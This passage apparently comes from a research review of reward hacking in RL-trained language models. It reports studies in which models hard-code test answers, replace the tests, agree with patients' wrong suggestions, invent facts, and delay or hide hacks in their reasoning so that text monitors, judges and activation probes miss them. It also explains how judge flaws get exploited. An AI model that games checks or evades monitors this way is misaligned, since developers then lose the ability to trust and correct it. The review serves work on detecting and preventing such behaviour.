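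Neither group trained a model against its measure. Zhou and Tao did so by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \max\!\left(0, \frac{\psi - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the rollout's group. Only rollouts that commit earlier than their group's average lose reward.

### The entry check

Before using a monitor in training, Zhou and Tao tested it on 256 saved rollouts from late in the unmonitored run. Half were hacks and half had passed the held-out tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that this is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half.

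Suppose two hacks have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest solutions have 0.6 and 0.2. The hack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a hack and an honest solution, so the AUROC is 0.75. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that ranks every hack above every honest solution has an AUROC of 1.

SCL reached 0.751, Cut 0.732 and an activation probe 0.775. All three met Zhou and Tao's threshold of 0.65. A language model that read the problem, the visible test, the reasoning and the code reached only 0.505. It gave hacks an average suspicion score of 0.96 and honest solutions 0.95, so its scores barely distinguished the two. The researchers therefore didn't train against it, and their experiment provides no direct evidence about a judge of reasoning text. The evidence for applying their conclusion to judges comes from runs like those of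 Anwar and colleagues.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they will be high or low enough to be useful in another setting. It also describes a fixed set of rollouts, and these came from a model that had never had an incentive to avoid the monitor.

### Equal scores and opposite outcomes

The table gives the results at step 120, with 128 rollouts per run. The score is SCL's ψ, except in the Cut runs, where it is the share of matching programs at the 25% cut.

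| Run | Median score | Hacks | Passes all tests | Fails the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| SCL, seed 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| SCL, seed 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| SCL, seed 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Cut, seed 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Cut, seed 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| Cut, seed 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% |

All six runs trained against SCL or Cut ended with a median suspicion score of zero, but their hacking shares varied widely. Among runs that differed only in seed, the share ranged from 16% to 94% with SCL and from 9% to 93% with Cut.

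Average scores are no more helpful than medians. With SCL, the averages were between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With Cut, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two, so a developer who chose the Cut model with the lowest average would have chosen the one that hacked most.

In the three runs with less hacking, 70 to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the held-out tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the other runs. Many outputs failed even the visible test, but 88 of the 90 that the researchers read were flawed but genuine attempts to solve the exercises.

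Hacking may have taken over in the three remaining runs too if training had continued. Every run began with a mixture of honest solutions and hacks, and hacking took over at steps 40 and 96 in two SCL runs and at step 54 in one Cut run. A developer who had stopped the later of those SCL runs at step 90 would have counted it among the better ones. Zhou and Tao therefore call the three remaining runs "mixed" and don't claim that the monitor controlled their behaviour.

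Three runs per monitor show that both outcomes can occur with the same low score, but they are too few to show how often each occurs or to rank the monitors. Even if all three SCL runs had turned to hacking and no Cut run had, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) would give p = 0.1. The researchers also discarded and repeated one Cut run because its model had stopped passing the visible test altogether.

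### How planning text lowers the score

In the three runs where hacking became dominant, the model usually began with generic planning text and introduced the hack only after the points where the monitor measured commitment. In two of these runs, all 128 rollouts began similarly, and nearly every hack was a hard-coded answer to the visible test.

The delay was long. A median of zero on SCL means that in more than half the rollouts, none of the twenty forced programs matched the submitted one, even when the model was given 90% of its reasoning. The length limit on forced programs doesn't explain this, because most submitted programs were far shorter than the limit.

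SCL and Cut were therefore still measuring roughly what their designers intended. The model committed late, but late commitment no longer indicated honest work. This explanation is less complete for SCL's seed 2, where 86 of the 113 hacks were not hard-coded answers to the visible test and the researchers haven't established what they were.

Honest solutions can also score low because a general program can be written in many ways, and the monitor counts two programs as different even if only a variable name differs. A model could therefore settle on the right algorithm early and still score zero. A short hard-coded answer has fewer variants, so it is easier to match. This difference probably helped SCL and Cut pass the entry check, but it also means a low score can come from variation in how the program is written as well as from late commitment.

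The way Zhou and Tao applied the penalty made low scores easy to reach. If seven rollouts in a group of eight score 0, the eighth loses 2.65 whether it scores 0.1 or 1. If all eight score 1, none of them loses anything. The penalty therefore pushes each rollout to commit later than the rest of its group, whatever the group's overall level, and the required 40 words of reasoning leave room for the delay. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that the zeros are partly a product of this design, but it doesn't explain why equally low scores accompanied such different behaviour.

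Repeated planning text is not a reliable warning sign either. In two of the runs trained against the activation probe, the model also opened its reasoning with stock phrases, but its median SCL score was 1.

### What held-out tests identify and what they miss

Zhou and Tao also tried to tell the runs apart by cutting the reasoning at 30%, a point neither monitor had used in training. The forced program matched the submitted one in at most 7% of rollouts in all six runs, whether hacking was common or rare. Neither deleting text from the middle of the reasoning nor rereading the model's activations separated the runs; only the held-out tests did. The model could lower its SCL score by rearranging its reasoning, but that didn't affect whether its program worked for inputs it hadn't seen.

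Held-out tests produce both false positives and false negatives, however. The 9 to 16% rates of apparent hacking in the mixed runs may include honest attempts with bugs, since even Anwar and colleagues' reference model had a rate of 7%.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked such classifications by hand. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with up to ten tests held out for each. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, which handle many of the test cases without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

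The tests also missed some misbehaviour. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Other submissions hard-coded a few cases and failed the visible tests, so a researcher who looked for hacks only among passing programs would have overlooked them.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACKTRACE* that a monitor should learn to recognise an attempt to game the tests, whether or not it succeeds. They collected 173,561 coding solutions from Qwen3-8B, using prompts that invited shortcuts. If an agent deletes one failing test but still fails another, a label based on test results would treat this as an honest failure, although the developer would want training to discourage the deletion. The researchers also found 150 solutions that passed the hidden tests but included special cases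 for the visible test inputs. Test results can't distinguish these from ordinary correct solutions.

A language model that reads the finished code can catch some of what tests miss. On Gabor and colleagues' clearly specified problems, GPT-5 caught every hack the researchers knew of and raised one false alarm. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed hacks, and no one had trained the agents against GPT-5. Such a model could serve as an additional behavioural check as long as developers keep its verdict out of the reward. If they train on the verdict, low suspicion from the model becomes as ambiguous as a low SCL score.

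### Activation probes and text monitors

Zhou and Tao's activation probe failed for a much simpler reason than SCL and Cut did. The researchers fitted it to activations at the end of the model's code, where it reached its AUROC of 0.775. During training, the software appended a question asking whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by a fixed "Yes", and applied the probe to the last token of that exchange. The probe's score at that token was about one billionth from the first recorded step to the last.

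A penalty that is the same for every rollout cancels out in GRPO, so it could not discourage hacking. The researchers had also added the probe's score directly to the training objective, but a score so close to its minimum provides almost no gradient. All three runs ended with hacking shares above 95%. The score was already near zero before the model had learned anything, so the low score did not result from the model learning to evade the probe.

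Zhou and Tao regard these runs as close to training with no monitor. On that reading, all four effectively unmonitored runs turned to hacking, compared with three of the six trained against SCL or Cut. This is weak evidence that the commitment penalty sometimes helped. Even if the penalty made no difference, all three mixed runs would fall among those six by chance one time in six.

The result in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is more encouraging about probes. After the models had learned to fool the text monitor, linear probes on activations from the reasoning still had high recall, which means that they caught a large share of the hacks. (Recall has to be read together with the false alarm rate, since a probe that flags everything has perfect recall.)

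The two results are compatible. In the workshop experiment, the reward penalised the text, and the probes read activations from the reasoning that produced it. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the reward was meant to penalise the activations, but the probe read them where it had no usable signal. Neither experiment tested whether a working probe keeps working when training penalises what it detects. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a lie-detecting probe under some settings, while Jiang and colleagues' probe penalty reduced cheating, so whether a probe keeps working seems to depend on the conditions.

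Choosing which position to probe is a recurring difficulty. The workshop researchers found that hacking decoupled the activations in the reasoning from those in the answer, so it is risky to fit a probe to one and apply it to the other. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three kinds of model on examples of reward hacking and tracked a probe's output through their reasoning. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, while in Falcon it depended on how much of the training data showed hacking. Further training can also affect some positions more than others. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes transferred between a base model and its post-trained version less well at the position where the answer is formed than on the text before it.

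Even at the right position, a probe may not transfer to a newly trained model. When Zhou and Tao applied their probe at the end of the code in the finished models, the SCL run with 88% hacks had a lower average score (0.25) than the one with 16% hacks (0.54). An entry check on one model's rollouts did not guarantee that the probe could compare other models.

When a model has not been trained against either kind of monitor, probes often do better than language models that read its text. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks in analysing reasoning and found that probes often beat a GPT-5.2 monitor on data unlike the examples used to develop the methods. So did simple classifiers based on word frequencies, which use only the text. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning from labelled examples rather than from access to activations. Jiang and colleagues built a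 monitor that uses both activations and simple features of the final files. It distinguished shortcuts from other attempts on the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.997.

Comparing attempts on the same problem is sensible, because otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the kind of prompt. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) found this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Zhou and Tao trained. Probes on its activations identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes fitted to one subject area mostly gave no improvement in another.

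### Reading a score together with a behavioural check

Of Zhou and Tao's ten runs, all those with a high commitment score had a great deal of hacking, but so did some of those with a low score. The table shows what an overseer can conclude from a monitor's score once held-out tests have also measured the model's behaviour.

| Suspicion score | Hacking on held-out tests | What the overseer can conclude |
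|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model seldom hacks in ways these tests detect, at this point in training. The tests support this conclusion, and the score adds little. Without comparison runs, it isn't clear that the penalty was responsible. |
| Low | High | The score is not measuring hacking. If it was low from the first step, the monitor may never have had a signal, as with the misplaced probe. If it fell during training, the model may have learned to satisfy the monitor and keep the hack. |
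| High | High | The model is hacking, and the monitor responds to something that accompanies it. The score may help to find individual hacks, but any penalty based on it has not stopped them. |
| High | Low | The monitor may be raising false alarms, for example because the model commits early to easy answers. The tests may also be missing failed attempts or heuristics that happen to pass, so someone should read a sample of the outputs. |

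## How a judge's errors shape what is learned

Zhou and Tao's entry check scored their monitors on saved rollouts. Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy the same way, by labelling a set of responses and counting how often the judge agrees with the labels. But once the verdict enters the reward, GRPO changes what the model writes, and the responses being judged look less and less like the ones in the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in training rewards. In one of these studies, an automatic checker caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

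The most direct evidence on how such errors affect training comes from studies of judges that read outputs. Lyu and colleagues studied judges of final answers, and Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied judges and activation probes. Neither study used a judge that reads reasoning text, so applying their results to such a judge is an inference. A model can probably satisfy a judge of reasoning text more easily while still hacking, because it can leave the hack out of its reasoning even though the hack must appear in its output.

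### Random and systematic errors

Two equally accurate judges can have very different effects on training. Suppose each misses 10% of hacks. The first misses them at random, so the average penalty for a hack is 0.9λ however the model explains it. The second catches every hack the model admits to in its reasoning and misses the other 10%, so only admitted hacks incur the penalty λ. GRPO then makes unadmitted hacks more common, and the judge's miss rate climbs from 10% towards 100%.

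*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the response is actually correct. A systematic error also depends on some property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword, which a model can learn to produce or avoid.

Random errors weaken the reward without changing what it favours. If a judge accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

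$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6, so right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, but the gap is only 60% of what it would be with a perfect judge. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths test although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, where J is still 0.4.

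To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues took a perfect checker for arithmetic problems and added flaws to it. In one version, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. In another version, the word was "Certainly". The model put it at the start of responses whose working was mostly sound, and its accuracy improved but levelled off too low. According to the researchers, the results differed because responses containing "python" were worse than average, so rewarding the word also rewarded bad arithmetic.

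The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. One flawed checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer mistakes but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

Wrongly rejecting good responses does less harm, but it also affects how a model writes. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A judge that wrongly flags certain honest remarks in reasoning text would presumably teach even a model that never hacked to stop making them.

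### Which flaw a model exploits first

A real judge has many flaws, and most of them may never matter in training. Lyu and colleagues predicted which one a model would exploit first from its *exposure*, the number of rewarded responses that the flaw should yield per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times a$$

N is the number of responses per step (256 here), p̂ is the share of the starting model's responses that show the pattern, and *a* is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. In one run, the starting model gave an almost empty response 2.46% of the time, and the judge accepted 69% of these, so the exposure was about 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69, or 4.3. The starting model wrote a stock opening phrase with no working only 0.66% of the time, and the judge accepted 86% of these, so the exposure was about 1.5. The model exploited the almost empty response first, at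 step 40, even though the judge was more likely to accept the stock phrase.

The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its only reward was the judge's verdict on its maths answers. The model almost never produced the 14 patterns on its own, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three seeds so that how often the model wrote a pattern did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

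They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the model wrote most often in only two. Exploitation also began in roughly half as many steps when exposure was twice as high.

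A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the trained model would exploit it. One small verifier was 97.9% accurate on the model's own answers, and the model it had been built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate verifier in all three seeds and the less accurate one in only one seed. The more accurate verifier accepted almost empty responses on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Such responses hardly appear in an ordinary accuracy test, so a developer who compared the two on normal answers would have chosen the verifier that was exploited more often.

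The researchers also blocked a pattern by rule and repeated the run. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of four cases. Blocking the pattern the model had originally exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, so fixing a judge's flaws one at a time may not help a developer much.

Exposure describes the starting model, so it predicts only the first exploitation. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. If the model still produces another pattern that the judge accepts more often, that pattern has a positive advantage. In the run with the almost empty responses, the stock phrase began to spread rapidly at step 50 and had replaced them by step 300.

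For a judge of reasoning text, the equivalent quantity would be the number of hacks per step that pass the tests and whose reasoning the judge does not flag. If 5% of 256 rollouts were successful hacks and the judge missed a tenth of them, that would be about 1.3 per step. A developer could estimate this before training by sampling the starting model and checking its outputs with held-out tests. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their main runs below an exposure of 1.92, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold for another task or kind of judge. Their evidence comes from one small model, known patterns and runs of 300 steps.

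*SimHack* (2026) also shows, across 325 training runs on coding problems, that the timing of hacking depends on the training settings and chance as well as the starting model's tendency to hack. Sampling more rollouts per prompt makes hacking begin earlier.

### Why hard prompts matter

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread.

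The judges were about equally easy to fool on both sets, so the difference comes from how responses are compared within each group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard prompts and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore stood out more on a hard prompt, where its advantage was about 2.6 times as large (1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8). Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, an accepted exploit would still get about twice the advantage on hard prompts.

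A pattern also has to do better than the model's other responses on average. If the judge accepts a fraction *a* of a pattern's occurrences and a fraction *q* of all responses, the pattern's expected advantage is about

$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern accepted 61% of the time, this is +0.94 on a hard prompt with *q* at 22%. On an easy prompt with *q* at 64%, it is −0.06, so training would slowly discourage the same exploit. Exposure omits this comparison, which helps explain why some high-exposure patterns did not become more common.

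The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But the mechanism is consistent with the illustrative hard-prompt group, where few honest solutions competed with the hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training them, and also found more hacking on harder tasks for most models and environments.

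### When a plain penalty fails

Wong and colleagues built three settings in which Qwen3-4B learned to hack without being fine-tuned on hacks or told to hack. They turned the model's reasoning off, so every monitor used the output or activations recorded while the model wrote it. They ran each experiment with ten seeds.

| Setting | Flaw in the reward | Hack the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems | The model's code can replace the function that runs the tests | Replacing the tests |
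| Answers to patients' questions | Agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion earns half the reward for a correct answer | Agreeing with the patient |
| One-paragraph biographies | Detail counts twice as much as accuracy | Inventing facts |

In the coding setting, the researchers first tried a plain penalty. When a monitor flagged a response, they subtracted as much reward as a correct solution would earn. One monitor was a judge running on Qwen3-235B, and the other was a probe trained to detect deception on unrelated examples. Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the starting model, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than a model trained without the flaw.

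Low initial accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors matched or beat the judge and the probe at preventing hacking and preserving what the model learned about coding. The real monitors had been at least as accurate before training, but their errors followed patterns that the model could learn.

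A monitor that makes random errors can still make honest attempts more rewarding than hacks if it is accurate enough. Code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and a flag subtracts 3. Wong and colleagues assume that an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns an average of 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

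At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. So a weak monitor isn't sufficient just because its errors are random, though a heavier penalty could compensate for them. Honest attempts would score higher than hacks once the penalty exceeded about 4.9, but honest work would also lose more to unearned penalties. No increase in the penalty would help with hacks that the monitor systematically misses.

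Wong and colleagues found that explanatory text was somewhat more common in the hacks the judge missed than in those it caught. Hacks also came with more explanatory text in judge-monitored runs than in unmonitored ones. The correlations were weak, so explanatory text accounts for only part of the judge's failure. The failure occurred even though the judge was instructed not to treat explanations as faithful accounts of what the code did. This weakness may be more serious in a judge that reads only reasoning text, because it has no code to compare with the explanation.

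Adding a second judge may not help much. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a related finding that the errors of nine leading judge models overlap so much that their combined votes are equivalent to about two independent ones.

Using a more capable judge, GLM 5.1 instead of Qwen3-235B, helped. Before training, the two performed almost equally well, with accuracies of 85.2% for GLM 5.1 and 85.7% for Qwen3-235B, and each caught about 67% of hacks. But GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained against it hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3-235B more accurate by the end of training but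 made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

### How the probes failed

Wong and colleagues used a working probe, unlike Zhou and Tao's misplaced one, but when they included it in the reward for their coding runs, the model still learned to evade it. They distinguished two kinds of failure by running the same responses through the starting and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. A low score in both means the model has found a kind of hack that the probe never detected, while a low score only in the trained model means training has changed the model's activations.

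The first kind appeared first. The activations also shifted, mainly around the layer that the probe read, but only after hacking had become common. The trainer never used the probe's gradients, so an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause the shift. The KL coefficient was 0.001, well within the range where Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a lie detector.

A probe trained on examples of the actual hack did much better. Wong and colleagues collected these examples from three unmonitored runs, then repeated the runs with a penalty from the new probe. The model did not hack in any of the three repeated runs, and its activations did not shift. With seven new seeds, which changed the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. Making a new probe for every run would be too expensive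 for most developers.

A shift can also occur in a run that looks successful. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never took up the hack, and nearly all the probe's flags were false alarms. Training gradually removed these false alarms by changing the activations. The low hacking rate and low suspicion score were both accurate, but the probe had become much less useful as a monitor. When the researchers tested it afterwards on saved hacks, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. If the model had discovered the hack later, the probe would have missed about half of the cases.

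### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

Instead of subtracting reward from responses that a monitor flags, Wong and colleagues also tried *screening*, which drops those responses from the comparison within the group so they get zero advantage. With probes, this prevented the shift in activations, since the model gained nothing by lowering a response's score further. It did not prevent hacking, because the model could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

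Even with perfect screening, which used the true labels to remove every successful hack, the model learned to hack in four of ten seeds. Some of the remaining responses replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, and others tried to replace the tests and failed. Neither kind counted as a hack, so training could still reinforce replacing the tests. Screening withholds the reward for a hack but, unlike a penalty, does not train the model to avoid it.

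Dropping flagged rollouts would not remove the incentive for unflagged hacks either. In the hard-prompt example, dropping the two flagged hacks would leave the unflagged one with an advantage of +2.24, between its values under the smaller and larger penalties. A developer who screens on reasoning text should therefore still expect some selection for hacks that the reasoning does not reveal, although screening, unlike a penalty, would not directly train the model against admitting a hack.

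Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor raised a flag. They measured the resulting pressure as the average penalty divided by the average of the other rewards over the first 20 steps. Runs under more pressure hacked less (the correlation was −0.65). With a small penalty or a monitor that seldom raised a flag, hacking increased the model's total reward despite the occasional penalty, so the model didn't need to evade the monitor.

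More pressure also made probe evasion more likely, although the relationship was weaker (a correlation of −0.24 between pressure and the shift in the probe's scores). The most extreme setting subtracted a penalty proportional to the probe's score, at twice the usual weight, so nearly every response was penalised. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote short, useless programs that the probe scored as harmless, which is the kind of drift that *RLVP* warns about. The researchers count these runs as failures even though the model no longer replaced the tests.

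Where a perfect checker exists, a developer can also use it on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed checker and the true one. When the flaw had merely limited learning, using the true checker every tenth step was enough to restore most of it. When the flaw had caused a collapse, the true checker was needed every second step. The model usually continued to produce the pattern that the flawed checker rewarded, but combined it with correct work. A developer using a judge of reasoning text could similarly let held-out tests decide the reward on some steps, but would then need other tests to measure hacking.

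### Using easier problems

Wong and colleagues also reduced hacking by training on easier problems, without changing the monitor. They prepared three sets of 992 coding problems on which the starting model averaged 20%, 38% and 49%. With no monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and the models trained on it solved about four percentage points more of the same test problems. They found the same trend when they trained against a judge or a probe.

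To check whether the easiest set had only delayed hacking, the researchers doubled those runs from 400 to 800 steps. The hacking rates hardly changed. They attribute this to honest solutions earning reward more often on easier problems, and so competing with the hack from the start. This explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' results.

The order of the problems may matter as well as their average difficulty. *SimHack* reports that moving from easy to hard prompts during training makes hacking worse. Wong and colleagues recommend either easier data or a curriculum (a planned order of problems), but tested only the easier data. A developer who trains on easy problems first and hard ones later could end up with more hacking than one who mixes them.

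### Monitors redesigned for training

For the medical and biography settings, Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes. They made the monitors flag more responses, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and changed the probes from penalising to screening. The table compares hacking rates after training with those of unmonitored models.

| Setting and monitor | Plain penalty | Redesigned version |
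|---|---|---|
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Medical, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |

In the medical setting, both redesigned monitors reduced hacking to the rate of a model trained without the flaw. The judge did this without lowering answer quality, while the probe lowered it by 1.2 points. In the biography setting, the redesigned judge suppressed hacking completely. These results are the main evidence that training against a monitor can work, and they come from different tasks than the one the researchers used to develop their advice.

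For the medical probe, overall accuracy had little to do with this success. In a test on saved responses, the probe caught 18% of hacks at a strict threshold and classified 62% of responses correctly. The threshold that worked in training caught 75% of hacks, but accuracy was 61% because the probe also flagged 48% of the other responses. A developer comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the second threshold. Screening removes a wrongly flagged response from training but does not teach the model that a good answer was bad, which may be why training worked despite so many false alarms.

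The biography results were less complete. The redesigned probe failed because it caught only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during the model's training, compared with 68% in its own training data. The redesigned judge stopped the hacking, but the share of claims that the verifier could support rose only from 23% before training to 32%, compared with 49% for a model trained without the flaw. Wong and colleagues emphasise that no method removed hacking entirely without reducing performance, and that a monitor can't replace a well-designed task.

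The researchers also knew what the hacks were and could label them, and they used some examples from the same settings to choose thresholds. Both steps are harder when a developer doesn't know what the model will learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

Some of these changes should work better than others when the judge reads reasoning text. Easier problems act through the task reward, so they should help regardless of what the judge reads. A more capable or more sensitive judge can help only while the reasoning still differs between hacks and honest solutions.

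## Training rewards that tie the reasoning to the output

A judge can tell hacks from honest solutions only if the reasoning behind them differs, and neither the task reward nor the judge's penalty preserves that difference. Researchers have tried three changes to training to keep the reasoning informative. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that predicts the output. Yan and Hewitt teach a model to state what its reward favours. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, withhold the reward when a model keeps reasoning after it could have given its answer.

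### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues add a term to the reward that estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. It uses the rollouts that GRPO samples anyway:

$$\hat{I}_i = \ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, z_i and o_i are the reasoning and output of rollout *i*, and K is the group size, 16 in these experiments. The first part measures how likely the output is after the reasoning from the same rollout. The second measures how likely that output is on average across all the group's reasoning texts. The estimate is positive if the output is more likely after its own reasoning than it is on average across the group.

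Suppose the model can write only two programs, a hack and an honest solution. It writes the hack 90% of the time after its reasoning admits hard-coding, and 30% of the time after its reasoning describes a general method. In a group of four rollouts, two admit hard-coding and two describe a general method, so the average likelihood is 0.6 for the hack and 0.4 for the honest solution.

| Rollout | Likelihood after own reasoning | Estimate | Total reward |
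|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted hack (two rollouts) | 0.9 | ln(0.9/0.6) = +0.41 | 0.16 |
| General method, honest solution | 0.7 | ln(0.7/0.4) = +0.56 | 2.22 |
| General method, hack | 0.3 | ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 | 1.72 |

The last column uses the researchers' settings for the Python exercises. They divide the estimate by the output length (50 tokens in this example), multiply the quotient by 20 and cap the result at 0.5. All four programs earn 1 for passing the visible tests, and the judge adds or subtracts 1. The honest solution and the unadmitted hack would both earn 2 without the new term, which gives the honest solution the higher total.

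It does not make admitting a hack worthwhile, because the judge's penalty is much larger. The method therefore works best when the model can find an honest solution. On a prompt the model cannot solve, an honest failure could earn at most 1.5 in this example, which is less than the unadmitted hack earns. If all four rollouts contained the same reasoning, every estimate would be zero and the term would favour none of them.

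The reward needs no labels and no definition of a hack, but it takes extra computation because the trainer has to score each of the 16 outputs after each of the 16 reasoning texts.

### Results, and a comparison with true labels

Anwar and colleagues compared this reward with an *oracle reward*, which adds 1 when the monitor's verdict on the reasoning matches the true label of the output and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. They added each one to the task reward and the judge's penalty. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps.

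| Task | Measure | Judge only | Judge and mutual information | Judge and oracle | True reward, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Hacks | 72.0% | 11.9% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| | Passes the true check | 25.4% | 71.2% | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| | Monitor accuracy | 28.5% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| Mathematics | Hacks | 96.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| | Passes the true check | 1.4% | 19.0% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
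| | Monitor accuracy | 6.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 90.2% |
| Lean | Hacks | 98.4% | 25.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| | Passes the true check | 0.6% | 23.3% | 31.9% | 34.1% |
| | Monitor accuracy | 0.8% | 51.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% |

With the mutual-information reward, the model unlearned the hacking it had picked up from fine-tuning on the Python exercises. In mathematics, hacking never became common. On Lean, it fell a great deal but persisted. The result on Lean was similar for Gemma-4-12B-IT, where the reward reduced hacking from 98% to 18%. In mathematics with the Llama judge, the penalty alone had failed in one run of three, but hacking stayed near zero when the researchers added the reward.

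The monitor's accuracy is high mostly because hacks are rare. On the Python exercises, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 88.1% of the time, almost as often as the real one. It would have been right more often than the real monitor in mathematics (98.7%) and on Lean (74.3%). On Lean, false alarms must have made up at least 23% of all rollouts. The table is therefore much better evidence that the reward reduces hacking than that it exposes the hacks that remain.

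The oracle reward did better, but it requires a true label for every training rollout. In the Python runs, an honest solution that the judge doesn't flag earns 3 in total. A hack earns 1 whether or not the judge flags it, because the judge's penalty and the oracle's bonus cancel, so hiding the hack brings no advantage. Even an honest failure earns more than a hack, at 2. A developer who had such labels could train on the true reward instead, which worked about as well. Anwar and colleagues present the oracle only as an upper limit on what training with knowledge of the monitor could achieve.

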